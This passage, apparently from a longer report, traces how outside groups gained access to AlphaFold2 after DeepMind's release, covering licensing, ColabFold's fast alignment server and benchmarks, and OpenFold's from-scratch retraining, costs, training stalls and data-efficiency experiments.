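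Friends at Google told Outeiral that individual employees there often had access to similar computing power. He described it as "beyond the wildest dreams" of most academics.

### Three licences

DeepMind licensed the code under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, which does not. It licensed the predictions it published itself under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit. In *Re: alphafold Debian packaging ?* (2022), a mailing-list thread about adding AlphaFold to the Debian operating system, a volunteer listed these terms and called the combination "nightmarish".

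The non-commercial restriction was still in force on 12 January 2022. DeepMind later moved the weights to CC BY 4.0 as well, as the project's instructions show in Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, an update to a copy of the code. RoseTTAFold's weights were also limited to non-commercial use. A drug company that wanted to run either network in its own projects therefore had to wait more than thirteen months after CASP14, compared with seven and a half months for a university laboratory.

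### How much the paper added to the talk

Outeiral felt "quite disappointed" by the paper because it held no surprises. The ideas matched what DeepMind had presented in 2020, and he attributed the result mainly to superb engineering and a large budget. But AlQuraishi was more impressed than before, and two of the things that surprised him help explain the trouble other groups had with the talk.

He had expected the map of residue pairs to act on the alignment through full cross-attention. Baker's laboratory had tried that first when it built RoseTTAFold, with poor results. AlphaFold2 uses a much lighter method. It computes attention within the alignment as usual, then adjusts the weights with a term from the map.

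The talk had also given a misleading impression of the 3D stage. DeepMind called it an SE(3)-equivariant Transformer, which was also the name of a network that other researchers had published, and many people guessed that the two were much the same. Much of the field spent the first half of 2021 experimenting with equivariant networks, and RoseTTAFold used the published kind. DeepMind's version, called invariant point attention, is far simpler. It also mattered less than people had thought. When DeepMind removed it, accuracy hardly changed, as long as the network still used "recycling", which feeds its finished prediction back in to be refined.

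So the talk covered the ideas well but was a poor guide to their relative importance. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi thought academics would have needed at least five or six years to reach AlphaFold2's level on their own. Soon after CASP14, he had estimated ten years and a friend had estimated two. He suspected that DeepMind's professional software engineering, which had made brute force unnecessary, would be the hardest part for universities to copy. He did not think computing power was the main obstacle.

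### Did RoseTTAFold force the release?

Baker's laboratory posted its preprint in mid-June 2021. Within days, Demis Hassabis announced that a full paper on AlphaFold2 was under review and that open-source code would accompany it. The two papers came out on the same day. The timing led many people to conclude that an academic competitor had pushed DeepMind into releasing its methods and code.

AlQuraishi, who had seen the manuscript as a reviewer, found that suggestion "humorous" and wrote that DeepMind had planned to open-source the code well before the RoseTTAFold preprint. Outeiral first suggested that RoseTTAFold might have put pressure on DeepMind, but he corrected his post after "a reputable source" told him that DeepMind had already promised open code in the manuscript it submitted on 11 May. The submission came four days before RoseTTAFold's blind test in CAMEO began and five weeks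 before the preprint.

These two accounts may not be independent, since Outeiral's unnamed source could have been a reviewer, perhaps even AlQuraishi. But AlQuraishi had been one of the sharpest critics of DeepMind's secrecy in December, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company. His account also fits what Hassabis told *Fortune* on the day of the release: "We pledged to share our methods and provide broad, free access".

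The preprint is therefore unlikely to have caused the decision, but it could have affected the date. *Nature* accepted the paper on 12 July and published it only three days later. The evidence also does not rule out more general pressure. In December DeepMind had said only that it was exploring ways to give broader access, so it seems to have decided on open code at some point in the next five months. During that time other researchers were complaining in public, and DeepMind must have known that some of them were trying to rebuild the system.

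### A database of finished predictions

Many biologists only want the structure of one known protein, and DeepMind soon let them look it up instead of running a prediction themselves. On 22 July 2021 it opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, whose bioinformatics institute, EMBL-EBI, hosts the database. Chemistry World's *Machine learning delivers 'human genome' moment for proteins* reported 350,000 structures at launch, including those of all roughly 20,000 human proteins. The rest came from 20 other organisms important in research, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*. A year later DeepMind extended the database to nearly every catalogued protein, and it now holds more than 200 million predictions, as *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*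 notes.

EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* also allows companies to use the predictions commercially. But a database of natural proteins doesn't help someone who has designed a new protein, wants to predict how two proteins bind, or has a sequence that nobody has catalogued. These users have to run the network.

### Why the released model was hard to run

The network itself was no longer the slow part. On a V100, a common data-centre GPU, running one AlphaFold2 model takes 0.6 minutes for a protein of 256 residues and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500. Memory use grows roughly with the square of the protein's length.

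However, the network needs a multiple sequence alignment before it can start. AlphaFold2 builds one with two established search programs, HMMer and HHblits. Both use profiles, which record how likely each amino acid is at each position in a family of proteins. A profile can detect relatives so distant that a direct comparison of two sequences would miss them, but comparing it with billions of sequences is slow. The journal version of *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) reports that the search can take hours for a single protein.

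The databases also take up more than two terabytes. Outeiral downloaded and unpacked them, but the program failed on his laptop. It worked on a server with about 300 gigabytes of memory and a GPU with about 20 gigabytes.

DeepMind had tested smaller searches on the CASP14 proteins by leaving out one or both of its collections of environmental sequences, which come mostly from DNA in samples such as soil and seawater. The average GDT_TS fell by 0.4 points without the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), 0.7 without MGnify, and 6.1 without either. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few changed by more than 20 points. A user could drop one collection fairly safely, but dropping both would occasionally ruin a prediction, and the user could not know in advance which one.

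DeepMind offered a cut-down option of its own, a notebook for Google Colaboratory, which is a free service that runs programs on Google's computers, including GPUs, from the user's browser. The notebook searched an environmental database one eighth of the usual size. Users avoided the download, but the search was still slow and the predictions were less accurate.

### How ColabFold works

*ColabFold* (Mirdita, Ovchinnikov and Steinegger, 2021) appeared as a preprint on 15 August, 31 days after DeepMind released the code. Milot Mirdita worked at a Max Planck institute in Göttingen, Sergey Ovchinnikov at Harvard and Martin Steinegger at Seoul National University. They kept DeepMind's network but changed almost everything around it.

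Their main change was to move the search off the user's machine. When someone pastes a sequence into the ColabFold notebook, the notebook sends it to a server that the developers run. There MMseqs2, a fast search program that Steinegger had helped to write, looks for related sequences, and the server sends back a finished alignment. The process goes as follows:

1. MMseqs2 searches UniRef, a large catalogue of known protein sequences. To save time it first compares the query with one representative of each group of similar sequences, which means 29.3 million comparisons instead of 277.5 million. This alone makes the search about ten times faster.
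2. It repeats the search three times. Each round builds a profile from the relatives found so far, so the next round can reach more distant ones. MMseqs2 then opens up the matching groups and aligns their individual members to the query.
3. With the profile from UniRef, it searches a database of environmental sequences in the same way.
4. The server filters the results down to a small but varied alignment and returns it to the notebook.
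5. The notebook runs AlphaFold2's models on a GPU, ranks the predictions by pLDDT, and displays the best one with plots of its estimated errors.

MMseqs2 is fastest when the whole database is in the server's memory, and the environmental collections BFD and MGnify were too big for that. Together they held 2.5 billion sequences and would have needed about 517 gigabytes. Mirdita and colleagues merged them, grouped similar sequences and kept only the ten most diverse in each group. This left 513 million sequences in 84 gigabytes. They later added sequences from viruses and from eukaryotes (such as fungi, plants and animals), which the original collections had covered poorly.

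The filter in the fourth step works because near-copies of a sequence add very little information. About 30 sufficiently different sequences are often enough for a good prediction. ColabFold sorts the relatives into five bands by their similarity to the query (up to 20% identical, 20 to 40%, and so on) and keeps the 3,000 most diverse in each. It does not filter bands with fewer than 1,000 sequences. If a protein has 20,000 close relatives and 400 distant ones, the filter cuts the close ones to 3,000 and keeps all 400 distant ones. The smaller alignment also needs less memory, which helps on Colaboratory because users cannot choose their GPU.

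ColabFold also saves time when it runs the network. Before AlphaFold2 can process a protein, software has to compile the model into GPU instructions for an input of that size. AlphaFold2 did this separately for each of its five models. ColabFold compiles one model and swaps in the weights of the other four, which saves seven minutes when there are no templates. For large batches, it also sorts the proteins by length and pads the shorter ones so proteins of similar length can share one compiled model.

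The remaining saving comes from stopping early. By default, AlphaFold2 runs five models and recycles each model's prediction three times. For easy proteins, all five usually give similar predictions, sometimes before the recycling is complete. ColabFold lets the user set a threshold, such as a pLDDT of 85, and stops as soon as a prediction reaches it.

### One protein from start to finish

The published timings allow a rough estimate for a single protein of about 256 residues:

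| Step | Time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.5 min | 1,762 proteins took 113 minutes on 24 processor cores; one query uses one core |
| Compile one model | 1.75 min | Skipping four compilations saves 7 minutes |
| Run five models | 3 min | 0.6 minutes each on a V100 |
| **Total** | **about 6 min** | |

If the first model reaches the threshold, the last step shrinks to 0.6 minutes or less and the total to about four minutes. These timings come from different machines, and users also have to wait for the notebook to install its software and perhaps for other people's searches. Still, the wait is short enough for a biologist to try an idea, look at the result and try another.

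In their preprint, Mirdita and colleagues reported that their search was about 16 times faster than AlphaFold2's, and in the journal version they reported 40 to 60 times. But a single prediction was only about five times faster overall, because a faster search doesn't speed up the network. For example, if the search takes 50 minutes and the network takes 10, making the search 50 times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 11. Any further improvement has to come mostly from the network.

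That is why the savings on compilation and early stopping matter so much for large batches. To test them, Mirdita and colleagues predicted structures for nearly all the proteins of *Methanocaldococcus jannaschii*, a heat-loving microbe. They excluded the 25 proteins longer than 1,000 residues, and the remaining 1,762 had an average length of 268. The search took just under two hours, or four seconds per protein, and the predictions took 46 hours on one GPU, or 94 seconds each. That is about 880 structures a day, which the paper's abstract rounds up to "close to 1,000". They estimated from 50 of the proteins that AlphaFold2 would have been about 90 times slower, so the same job would have taken it roughly six months.

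The shortcuts reduced accuracy only slightly. On the 50 sampled proteins, average pLDDT was 90.7 for AlphaFold2 and 89.3 for ColabFold with early stopping. Because pLDDT is the model's own estimate of its accuracy, this is weaker evidence than a comparison with real structures, which the group made for the CASP14 targets.

### ColabFold, AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold compared

ColabFold can also run RoseTTAFold, so Mirdita and colleagues could give AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold the same alignments. The table shows average TM-scores on 91 protein domains from CASP14, 28 of them from free-modelling targets.

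| System | Free modelling | All targets |
|---|---|---|
| ColabFold with AlphaFold2 | 0.826 | 0.887 |
| ColabFold with AlphaFold2, larger environmental database | 0.818 | 0.886 |
| AlphaFold2 with its own search | 0.790 | 0.888 |
| DeepMind's Colaboratory notebook | 0.744 | – |
| ColabFold with RoseTTAFold | 0.620 | 0.754 |

Across all targets, ColabFold was as accurate as AlphaFold2, even though AlphaFold2 used templates and ColabFold did not. ColabFold appeared to do better on the free-modelling targets, but its developers had used those same targets to tune its search settings, so that result probably overstates its accuracy.

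This comparison measures the gap between RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold2 more cleanly than anything in the RoseTTAFold paper, because both networks used identical alignments. RoseTTAFold, run in its more accurate PyRosetta version, scored 0.13 lower over all targets and 0.21 lower on the free-modelling targets, which are the hardest. Neither network had trained on MMseqs2 alignments, so the unfamiliar input should not have handicapped only one of them. RoseTTAFold's average of 0.62 on the free-modelling targets suggests that it often got the overall fold right, since the usual threshold for that is 0.5, but it was far below AlphaFold2's 0.83.

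ColabFold's average score hid a large failure in the search for one target, T1084, on which ColabFold with AlphaFold2 scored only 0.457. When the group turned off one of MMseqs2's filters, the score rose to 0.872, which showed that the network could make a good prediction but had received a bad alignment. More recycling also helped, mainly for proteins with few known relatives. Using twelve rounds instead of three raised the average over the CASP14 targets to 0.898.

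### Complexes within days

DeepMind had released AlphaFold2 as a tool for single chains. Within days, outsiders found that it could also predict complexes. Yoshitaka Moriwaki, who later joined the ColabFold project, connected two proteins with a long linker of glycine, a small and flexible amino acid, and entered the result as a single protein. Minkyung Baek then showed that the linker was unnecessary, because AlphaFold2 also worked with her trick from RoseTTAFold, a jump in the residue numbers between the two proteins.

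It works because AlphaFold2 encodes the separation between each pair of residues along the chain only up to 32, and anything further apart counts as 32. If the first protein ends at residue 150 and the second starts at 351, residues in different proteins are always at least 201 places apart. The network then has no information that the two proteins belong to the same chain, and treats them as separate chains.

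ColabFold built this in. It also pairs the alignments, placing sequences from the same species in the same row so that the network can detect positions in the two proteins that vary together. In October 2021 DeepMind posted AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained for complexes, and ColabFold added that too. On a test of 17 complexes the new model was the most accurate overall, though the numbering trick still did better on some. Another group used ColabFold's predictions to help determine the structure of the human nuclear pore, a huge assembly that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus.

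Baek contributed to the best-known alternative to AlphaFold2 and, a few weeks later, helped make AlphaFold2 itself more useful. Once the code was public, outsiders could add a capability to AlphaFold2 in days, whereas building a rival network had taken them months.

### Access without independence

ColabFold let people use AlphaFold2, but its developers had not reproduced it. They trained no weights, and their success is not evidence that they could have. If DeepMind had not released its weights, the public might have had the same notebooks and fast search with RoseTTAFold, which had an average TM-score of about 0.75 instead of AlphaFold2's 0.89.

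The project also had closer ties to DeepMind than most outside efforts. Steinegger co-authored the AlphaFold2 paper, and Mirdita and colleagues thank Jumper and two other DeepMind researchers for answering questions about the system. DeepMind, in turn, had used MMseqs2 to build BFD. In 2021, ColabFold's notebooks ran DeepMind's model on free GPUs from Google, whose parent company also owns DeepMind, and used an academic service for the sequence search.

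That search service is a weak point. By default, every notebook sends its queries to the same server, which at the time of the paper had 28 processor cores and 768 gigabytes of memory. If it fails or becomes overloaded, all those users lose their usual source of alignments. Using the server also sends a researcher's sequence outside the laboratory, which may be unacceptable to a company with a confidential drug target.

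Users can avoid the shared server by uploading their own alignment or, since the software is open source, by installing ColabFold and its databases locally. But a local search of the full database used up to 308 gigabytes of memory in the microbe test, about as much as the server on which Outeiral had run the original AlphaFold2. MMseqs2's developers have since produced a version that runs the search on GPUs, so a laboratory with its own copy of the databases no longer needs dozens of processor cores to get alignments quickly.

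ColabFold remained a standard tool four years after its launch. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold*, a laboratory protocol from July 2025, tells researchers to look for their protein in the public database first. If it is missing, they can run the open-source code themselves or use a cloud service. The protocol names two such services, ColabFold for AlphaFold2 and DeepMind's AlphaFold Server for AlphaFold3. Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form offers the AlphaFold3 weights only for non-commercial use and at the company's "sole discretion".

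## OpenFold, AlphaFold2 retrained from scratch

ColabFold's users still depended on weights that DeepMind had trained. To build OpenFold, Mohammed AlQuraishi, by now a professor at Columbia University, and his collaborators wrote the training code that DeepMind had held back, rebuilt the training data, and trained new weights that were about as accurate as DeepMind's. They released the new weights on 22 June 2022, almost 19 months after John Jumper's talk and 11 months after DeepMind published its code. They still relied on AlphaFold2 for about three quarters of their training examples, which were structures it had predicted.

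### Why researchers wanted a trainable copy

Laboratories could use the released weights to run AlphaFold2 and adjust it modestly. Adapting it to a very different task meant retraining it, which required the unreleased training code and alignments. Only DeepMind could do this, as it had for AlphaFold-Multimer.

In *OpenFold*, a talk on the project, AlQuraishi (2023) gave other examples of tasks that would need retraining, such as predicting the structures of antibodies or the alternative shapes a single protein can take. He also complained that DeepMind had not optimised AlphaFold2 for commercially available hardware, which made very large batches of predictions impractical. Nobody outside DeepMind could study how the training data affected accuracy. Testing whether the network can predict a kind of fold it has never seen, for example, requires training it without that kind of fold.

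The team also wanted a model that drug companies could use, since DeepMind's licence for the weights originally barred commercial use. This goal "became irrelevant" once DeepMind relaxed the licence, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, which is partly based on an interview with AlQuraishi. The article also reports that many other groups settled for fine-tuning AlphaFold2 (training it a little further from its existing weights) because computing the alignments took so much computing power.

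### Who built it, and when

AlQuraishi had thought for years that academic laboratories were badly organised for this kind of work. After the first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018, he called the result "a serious indictment of academic science", according to Understanding AI. He considered the typical laboratory, with one senior scientist and a handful of students, too small for a problem like protein folding. He wanted better software engineering and much more computing power. In 2021 he founded OpenFold with Nazim Bouatta of Harvard Medical School and Gustaf Ahdritz, who became first author of its papers.

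OpenFold (2022), the press release announcing a non-profit consortium, lists the founding members as AlQuraishi's laboratory, three biotechnology companies (Arzeda, Cyrus Biotechnology and Outpace Bio) and Prescient Design, part of the drug company Genentech. Amazon's cloud division hosts the data. Other pharmaceutical companies later helped pay for further research in return for a say in its direction.

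| Date | Milestone | Months after the talk | Months after DeepMind's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | First archived code | 11.5 | 4 |
| 22 June 2022 | Trained weights, full training code and alignments | 18.5 | 11 |
| 22 November 2022 | Preprint | 23.5 | 16 |
| 14 May 2024 | Journal paper | 41.5 | 34 |

The code archived as OpenFold (2021) translated the program DeepMind had released for making predictions from JAX, Google's machine learning framework, into PyTorch, which most researchers use. The June 2022 release is the one that counts as a reproduction, because it included newly trained weights and everything needed to train more. The later dates reflect the publishing process more than the time it took to catch up. The journal received the paper in August 2023, more than a year after the weights became public, and took nine months to review and publish it.

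The preprint, *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2022), has 28 authors, seven of them at the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA, the Flatiron Institute, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, Stability AI and the volunteer group OpenBioML provided computing time, according to the journal version, *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024). The project also had several deep-learning engineers, many of them employed by companies, whereas Baker's laboratory had none when it built RoseTTAFold. OpenFold is therefore a poor guide to what a university laboratory could have done alone.

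### Rebuilding the training data

The experimental structures were public, but DeepMind had not released its alignments. The OpenFold team recomputed them and published the results as a dataset, which *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail.

For each of the roughly 140,000 different protein chains in the PDB in spring 2022, the team made three alignments with the same slow, sensitive search programs that DeepMind used. One came from UniRef90, a catalogue of known proteins, another from MGnify, and the third from Uniclust30, a clustered catalogue, combined with the Big Fantastic Database.

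The training also needed proteins without experimental structures, for the self-distillation step. The team selected them as follows:

1. It searched Uniclust30 against itself, which gave one alignment for each of about 16 million clusters of similar proteins.
2. It removed the alignment whose main protein turned up in the largest number of other alignments, and repeated this until every remaining main protein appeared only in its own. This left a set with little overlap.
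3. It dropped proteins shorter than 200 residues or longer than 1,024.
4. It dropped alignments with fewer than 200 sequences.
5. It predicted a structure for each of the 270,262 proteins that were left, using DeepMind's released weights.

DeepMind had got 355,993 proteins from the same starting database. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect the difference arose in the second step, which DeepMind's paper describes ambiguously. The difference apparently did little harm, but it shows that a careful team could follow the published method and still get a different dataset.

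The alignments took more than four million hours of computation on machines that the Flatiron Institute provided. If those are hours on a single processor core, at an assumed price of five cents each, the alignments cost about $200,000. Preparing the data may therefore have cost more than training the network. Other groups did not need to repeat the work, though, because the team released the whole dataset under a licence that allows any use with credit.

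### The training run

OpenFold uses AlphaFold2's architecture with the mathematics unchanged, so either program can run with the other's weights. The team could therefore check the network by loading DeepMind's weights into OpenFold. If the predictions matched AlphaFold2's, the network had to be right, and any later problem had to come from the training. According to OpenFold's documentation, the team followed DeepMind's released code where it disagreed with the paper, so the project tested the paper and the code together. For the training procedure, the team had only the written description.

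The final training set combined about 132,000 different experimental structures with the 270,000 predicted ones. In the predicted structures, the team hid any residue with a pLDDT below 50, so that the network would not learn from AlphaFold2's least certain guesses. Training had three phases, and a "sample" here means one piece cut from one protein:

1. **Initial training, 10 million samples.** Each piece had up to 256 residues, with a main alignment of up to 128 sequences and a rougher summary of another 1,024.
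2. **Fine-tuning, 1.5 million samples.** The pieces grew to 384 residues and the alignments to 512 and 5,120 sequences. The team also added a penalty for physically impossible structures, such as those with two atoms in the same place.
3. **Confidence training, 0.5 million samples.** The network learned to estimate the TM-score of its own predictions.

The team trained OpenFold on 44 A100 GPUs, NVIDIA's main data-centre chip at the time. Each GPU held one protein, so one round covered 44. DeepMind had used batches of 128, and the team came close by adding up the gradients from three rounds before each weight update, for a batch of 132.

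Ahdritz and colleagues put the total at about 50,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per A100-hour, that comes to:

50,000 GPU-hours ÷ 44 GPUs ≈ 1,136 hours ≈ 47 days

50,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $100,000

The cost would double at $4 an hour. The number of GPU-hours is also uncertain, since Weights & Biases' *OpenFold*, an article from the week of the release, gives about 100,000. By the paper's figure, OpenFold used about nine times as many GPU-hours as RoseTTAFold's final run, and on newer chips. That figure is near the top of the 26,000 to 53,000 estimated above for a single AlphaFold2 run.

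Fitting the network into memory took a lot of engineering. AlphaFold2 has only about 93 million weights, which is small for a modern network, but it produces huge intermediate results, some of them 12 gigabytes during fine-tuning. JAX saves memory by compiling a program before running it, which PyTorch did not do. An early version of OpenFold that closely copied DeepMind's code often crashed with as little as 40% of the GPU's memory in use, because the free space was in fragments too small to hold the next result. The team rewrote the attention steps as custom GPU code and changed many operations to overwrite old data instead of copying it.

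This work also made OpenFold three to four times faster than AlphaFold2 at prediction in the team's tests. It let OpenFold handle proteins and complexes of more than 4,000 residues on one GPU, whereas AlphaFold2 ran out of memory beyond 2,500. Other groups built faster training systems on OpenFold's code, and Meta used parts of it in ESMFold.

### How closely it matched AlphaFold2

The main comparison used nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, the continuous blind test, collected over the three months ending 16 January 2022. Ahdritz and colleagues report an average lDDT, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.911 for OpenFold and 0.913 for AlphaFold2. The difference has no practical importance, but these figures do not support the consortium's earlier claim in a press release that OpenFold was more accurate on average.

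Two features of this test favoured OpenFold slightly. Its training data included PDB structures up to December 2021, while AlphaFold2's stopped at April 2018. The team also saved snapshots of the network when its score on these same CAMEO proteins peaked, which partly selected for a good result. This selection can't have mattered much, because OpenFold's notes on the June 2022 weights list a score of 0.909 for the snapshot at the end of the initial phase, before any selection. The other snapshots scored between 0.901 and 0.910. A second full run, done later with an improved training procedure, reached 0.902.

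CASP15, the 2022 round, provides a cleaner check, because its proteins played no part in choosing the snapshots. OpenFold was still training for much of the contest, so the team ran it on the targets afterwards:

| System | Mean GDT_TS, 90 domains | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold | 73.8 | 68.6 to 78.8 |
| AlphaFold2 | 74.6 | 69.7 to 79.2 |

The intervals are wide mainly because some targets are much harder than others. Both systems were tested on the same targets, so comparing them target by target is more informative. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the targets. In three examples that Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate, the two systems' predictions differ by 0.2 to 0.3 Å, a fraction of the width of an atom.

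OpenFold matches AlphaFold2 on average, but the team found a difference in how the two models use templates. A bug in the initial training phase removed the templates from every self-distillation example, so the network was trained with templates only on the quarter of its examples that came from the PDB. The finished model seems not to use the amino acid sequence of a template, and it does worse than AlphaFold2 on some tasks that depend on templates. After the team fixed the bug, shorter training runs behaved normally. The team did not repeat the full run because of the cost, and it advises people who need templates to load DeepMind's weights into OpenFold instead.

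Uni-Fold, another group's retraining project, found a further mistake in OpenFold. To keep training stable, AlphaFold2 limits the size of the correction from each protein, but OpenFold limited only the combined correction from each batch. Uni-Fold's experiments suggest that DeepMind's method produces slightly more accurate predictions.

### The runs that stalled

The most instructive problem was that some runs stalled early in training. In most runs, the lDDT on the CAMEO proteins rose to about 0.83 after a few thousand steps (updates of the weights) and then improved slowly. In the stalled runs, it stuck between 0.30 and 0.35, which is too low to be useful. Outside developers who used the code saw the same thing, with nearly the same numbers, on different machines and with different versions of the network. If they let a stalled run continue past 10,000 steps, its lDDT usually jumped above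 0.8 and training continued normally.

The fix changed how training measures error. AlphaFold2's main measure is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). The program lays the predicted structure over the real one so that a single residue matches in position and orientation, then measures how far every atom is from where it should be. It repeats this for each residue and averages the distances. It usually also "clamps" them, counting any distance above a fixed maximum as the maximum.

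With clamping, if an atom is far beyond the maximum, moving it a little closer does not change the score, so the network gets no information about which way to move it. Early in training, nearly every atom is in the wrong place, so the network learns very little from a clamped protein.

DeepMind's procedure clamped entire batches at random, with a probability of 0.9. Nine batches out of ten were therefore almost worthless at the start, and long unlucky streaks were common. The chance that any ten batches in a row are all clamped is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The new procedure makes the same random choice separately for each protein. The share of clamped proteins is still 90%, but a batch of 132 now contains about 13 unclamped ones, and the chance that it contains none is:

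0.9¹³² ≈ 0.0000009

That is about one in a million, so practically every update has something to learn from.

With DeepMind's procedure, two of five test runs learned quickly, two learned late and one never did. With the new procedure, all 15 runs learned quickly and reached high accuracy about 30% sooner. OpenFold's change log, *Releases*, credits the new procedure to a first-time contributor whose user name matches Arkadiusz Nowaczynski, one of the co-authors at NVIDIA.

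Papers rarely convey this kind of knowledge. DeepMind described clamping clearly enough for the OpenFold team to copy it, but a group that did so could still get a failed run and not know whether it had a bug or just needed to wait or start again. Even after finding a fix, Ahdritz and colleagues could not determine whether the stalling came from an error in their own code or from AlphaFold2's design.

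The main training run used the old procedure but happened to learn normally, so the stalls did not hold the project back much. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that AlphaFold2 was such a "marvel of engineering" that the first training run was largely enough to replicate it. The stalls were a bigger problem for experiments that needed dozens of short runs, where a few random failures could be mistaken for a real effect.

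### Most of the accuracy in 3% of the time

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of its total training time, and about 95% after 2,500. On 44 GPUs, 1,500 GPU-hours take 34 hours and cost $3,000 at the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

A network at ninety per cent of its final accuracy still falls well short of the finished one, with an lDDT of about 0.82 compared with 0.91. The GLYAT crystal showed how much small improvements in a model can matter to an experimentalist. Briefly trained networks also miss the rarer kinds of local structure and are poor at distinguishing good models of a protein from bad ones, which the finished network does well. Fine-tuning adds little to the overall scores. It mainly removes chemically impossible details, and does most of that soon after it begins.

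The early rise is most useful to people designing new networks, who can usually find out in a day or two, instead of seven weeks, whether a change helps. A group could test about 33 ideas in the computing time of one full run. RoseTTAFold's designers had to compare a dozen versions with little computing power, and DeepMind presumably tried many more. OpenFold's result suggests that this kind of search takes less computing than a full training run would imply, if early results predict later ones.

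The team also used its snapshots to study how the network learned, which DeepMind's finished weights alone could not show. The network predicted short stretches of a protein correctly before it could arrange them. At step 1,000, pieces of ten residues scored above 50 on GDT_TS, while whole proteins scored below 10. By step 3,000, the scores were about 90 and 70. Helices, where the chain coils like a spring, appeared before sheets, where several strands lie side by side, and the rarer shapes came last. Individual helices tended to go from missing to complete almost at once. The network's confidence estimates were too high at first, then too low before they settled.

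### Training on a fraction of the data

Because short training runs took little compute, the team could test how much data the network needs. It trained new copies on random selections of PDB chains, for at least 7,000 steps each. It left out the self-distillation set because AlphaFold2's predictions would have leaked information from the structures the team was trying to withhold.

| Training chains | Share of the full set | lDDT |
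|---|---|---|
| About 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 (after 20,000 steps) |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | above 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

When trained on 10,000 protein chains, OpenFold did almost as well as when trained on the full set. With 1,000, it scored slightly higher than the first AlphaFold, which was trained on more than 100,000 chains and had a median score of 0.62 at CASP13. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold2's design is 100 times more data-efficient than its predecessor's. That figure is rough, because the two scores come from different sets of proteins and the newer network could use larger sequence databases, but even a tenfold improvement would be large.

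A random selection of 1,000 chains still includes many kinds of protein, so for a harder test the team withheld whole categories defined by a classification called CATH. Its broadest level, class, separates proteins made mostly of helices from those made mostly of sheets and those that mix the two. Architecture describes how the helices and sheets are arranged in space, and topology also includes the order in which the chain connects them. The PDB proteins that CATH covers fall into 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

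The team set aside 100 topologies for testing and trained on all the others, then on half, a tenth and a twentieth of them. It did the same with architectures, setting aside five. Finally, it trained one network almost entirely on helical proteins and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Because each experiment had its own test proteins, the team also ran every network on the same CAMEO set:

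| Training set | Average lDDT on CAMEO |
|---|---|
| All remaining topologies | 0.806 |
| 50% of them | 0.786 |
| 10% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 0.567 |
| All remaining architectures | 0.795 |
| 50% of them | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.627 |
| 5% (a single architecture) | 0.586 |
| Mostly helices | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheets | 0.713 |

Variety in the training data matters more than quantity. The network trained on a tenth of the topologies had about 6,400 chains, but it did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. None of these networks failed completely, though. A network trained on only one of the 42 architectures did nearly as well as the first AlphaFold, and the two trained mostly on helices or mostly on sheets scored above 0.7 on proteins that combine both.

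The networks' weakness on structures that were rare in their training data was easier to see in individual proteins. The network trained on helices predicted a helical channel protein from rice well. But for a human protein made almost entirely of sheets, it put the chain in roughly the right region without forming proper strands, and inserted a small helix. The training sets were not perfectly pure, since proteins in the "mostly helices" class contain a few sheets.

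Ahdritz and colleagues think the network learns mainly from local patterns and can therefore assemble folds it has never seen. A later paper, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, gives reason for caution. It attributes AlphaFold's successes on proteins that can switch between two folds to memory. DeepMind had not released the data needed to tell whether AlphaFold2 had probably seen these structures in training, so the researchers checked OpenFold's public list of training chains and found all the structures there. The two results are compatible, because a network may be able to work out a typical new fold from local patterns and still need to have seen a protein's unusual second shape.

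### Was data a barrier?

Every group could download the PDB, and these experiments suggest that a small part of it would have been enough to pass the previous state of the art. DeepMind's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from the design of its network and its skill in training it, rather than from access to experimental structures. Ahdritz and colleagues argue this too, and add that better designs may matter more than bigger datasets in fields where data are expensive.

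They also point out a serious limitation. AlphaFold2 learns to predict structures from alignments, which already contain a great deal of structural information. Earlier methods could use alignments alone to work out which residues touch, without training on any known structures. A training set of 1,000 chains is therefore larger than it sounds, because each chain comes with hundreds or thousands of related sequences, gathered over decades of sequencing. The PDB holds only 1,664 structures of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. These results suggest that might be enough, but nobody had shown that the same design would work on problems where related sequences carry no such signal.

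Retraining AlphaFold2 exactly as DeepMind had required alignments that contained no secret information but took four million hours of computation, which few academic groups could spare. A group willing to accept an lDDT of 0.81 could have avoided most of that computation, because it would have needed alignments for only 10,000 PDB chains and none of the 16 million from Uniclust30. Nobody knew this before OpenFold, and finding it out required the full dataset.

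### How independent was it?

The team trained OpenFold "from scratch" in the sense that its weights started as random numbers, but it learned from AlphaFold2's predictions as well as from experimental structures. DeepMind's self-distillation had used predictions from a preliminary network trained on the PDB alone. OpenFold used predictions from the finished AlphaFold2 instead. Ahdritz and colleagues say they did this because training the full model from scratch was prohibitively expensive.

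| Ingredient | Where OpenFold got it |
|---|---|
| Network design | DeepMind's paper and code |
| Training procedure | Rewritten from DeepMind's paper |
| Experimental structures | PDB |
| Alignments | Recomputed from public databases, including one from DeepMind |
| Structures for self-distillation | Predicted by AlphaFold2 |
| Final weights | Newly trained |

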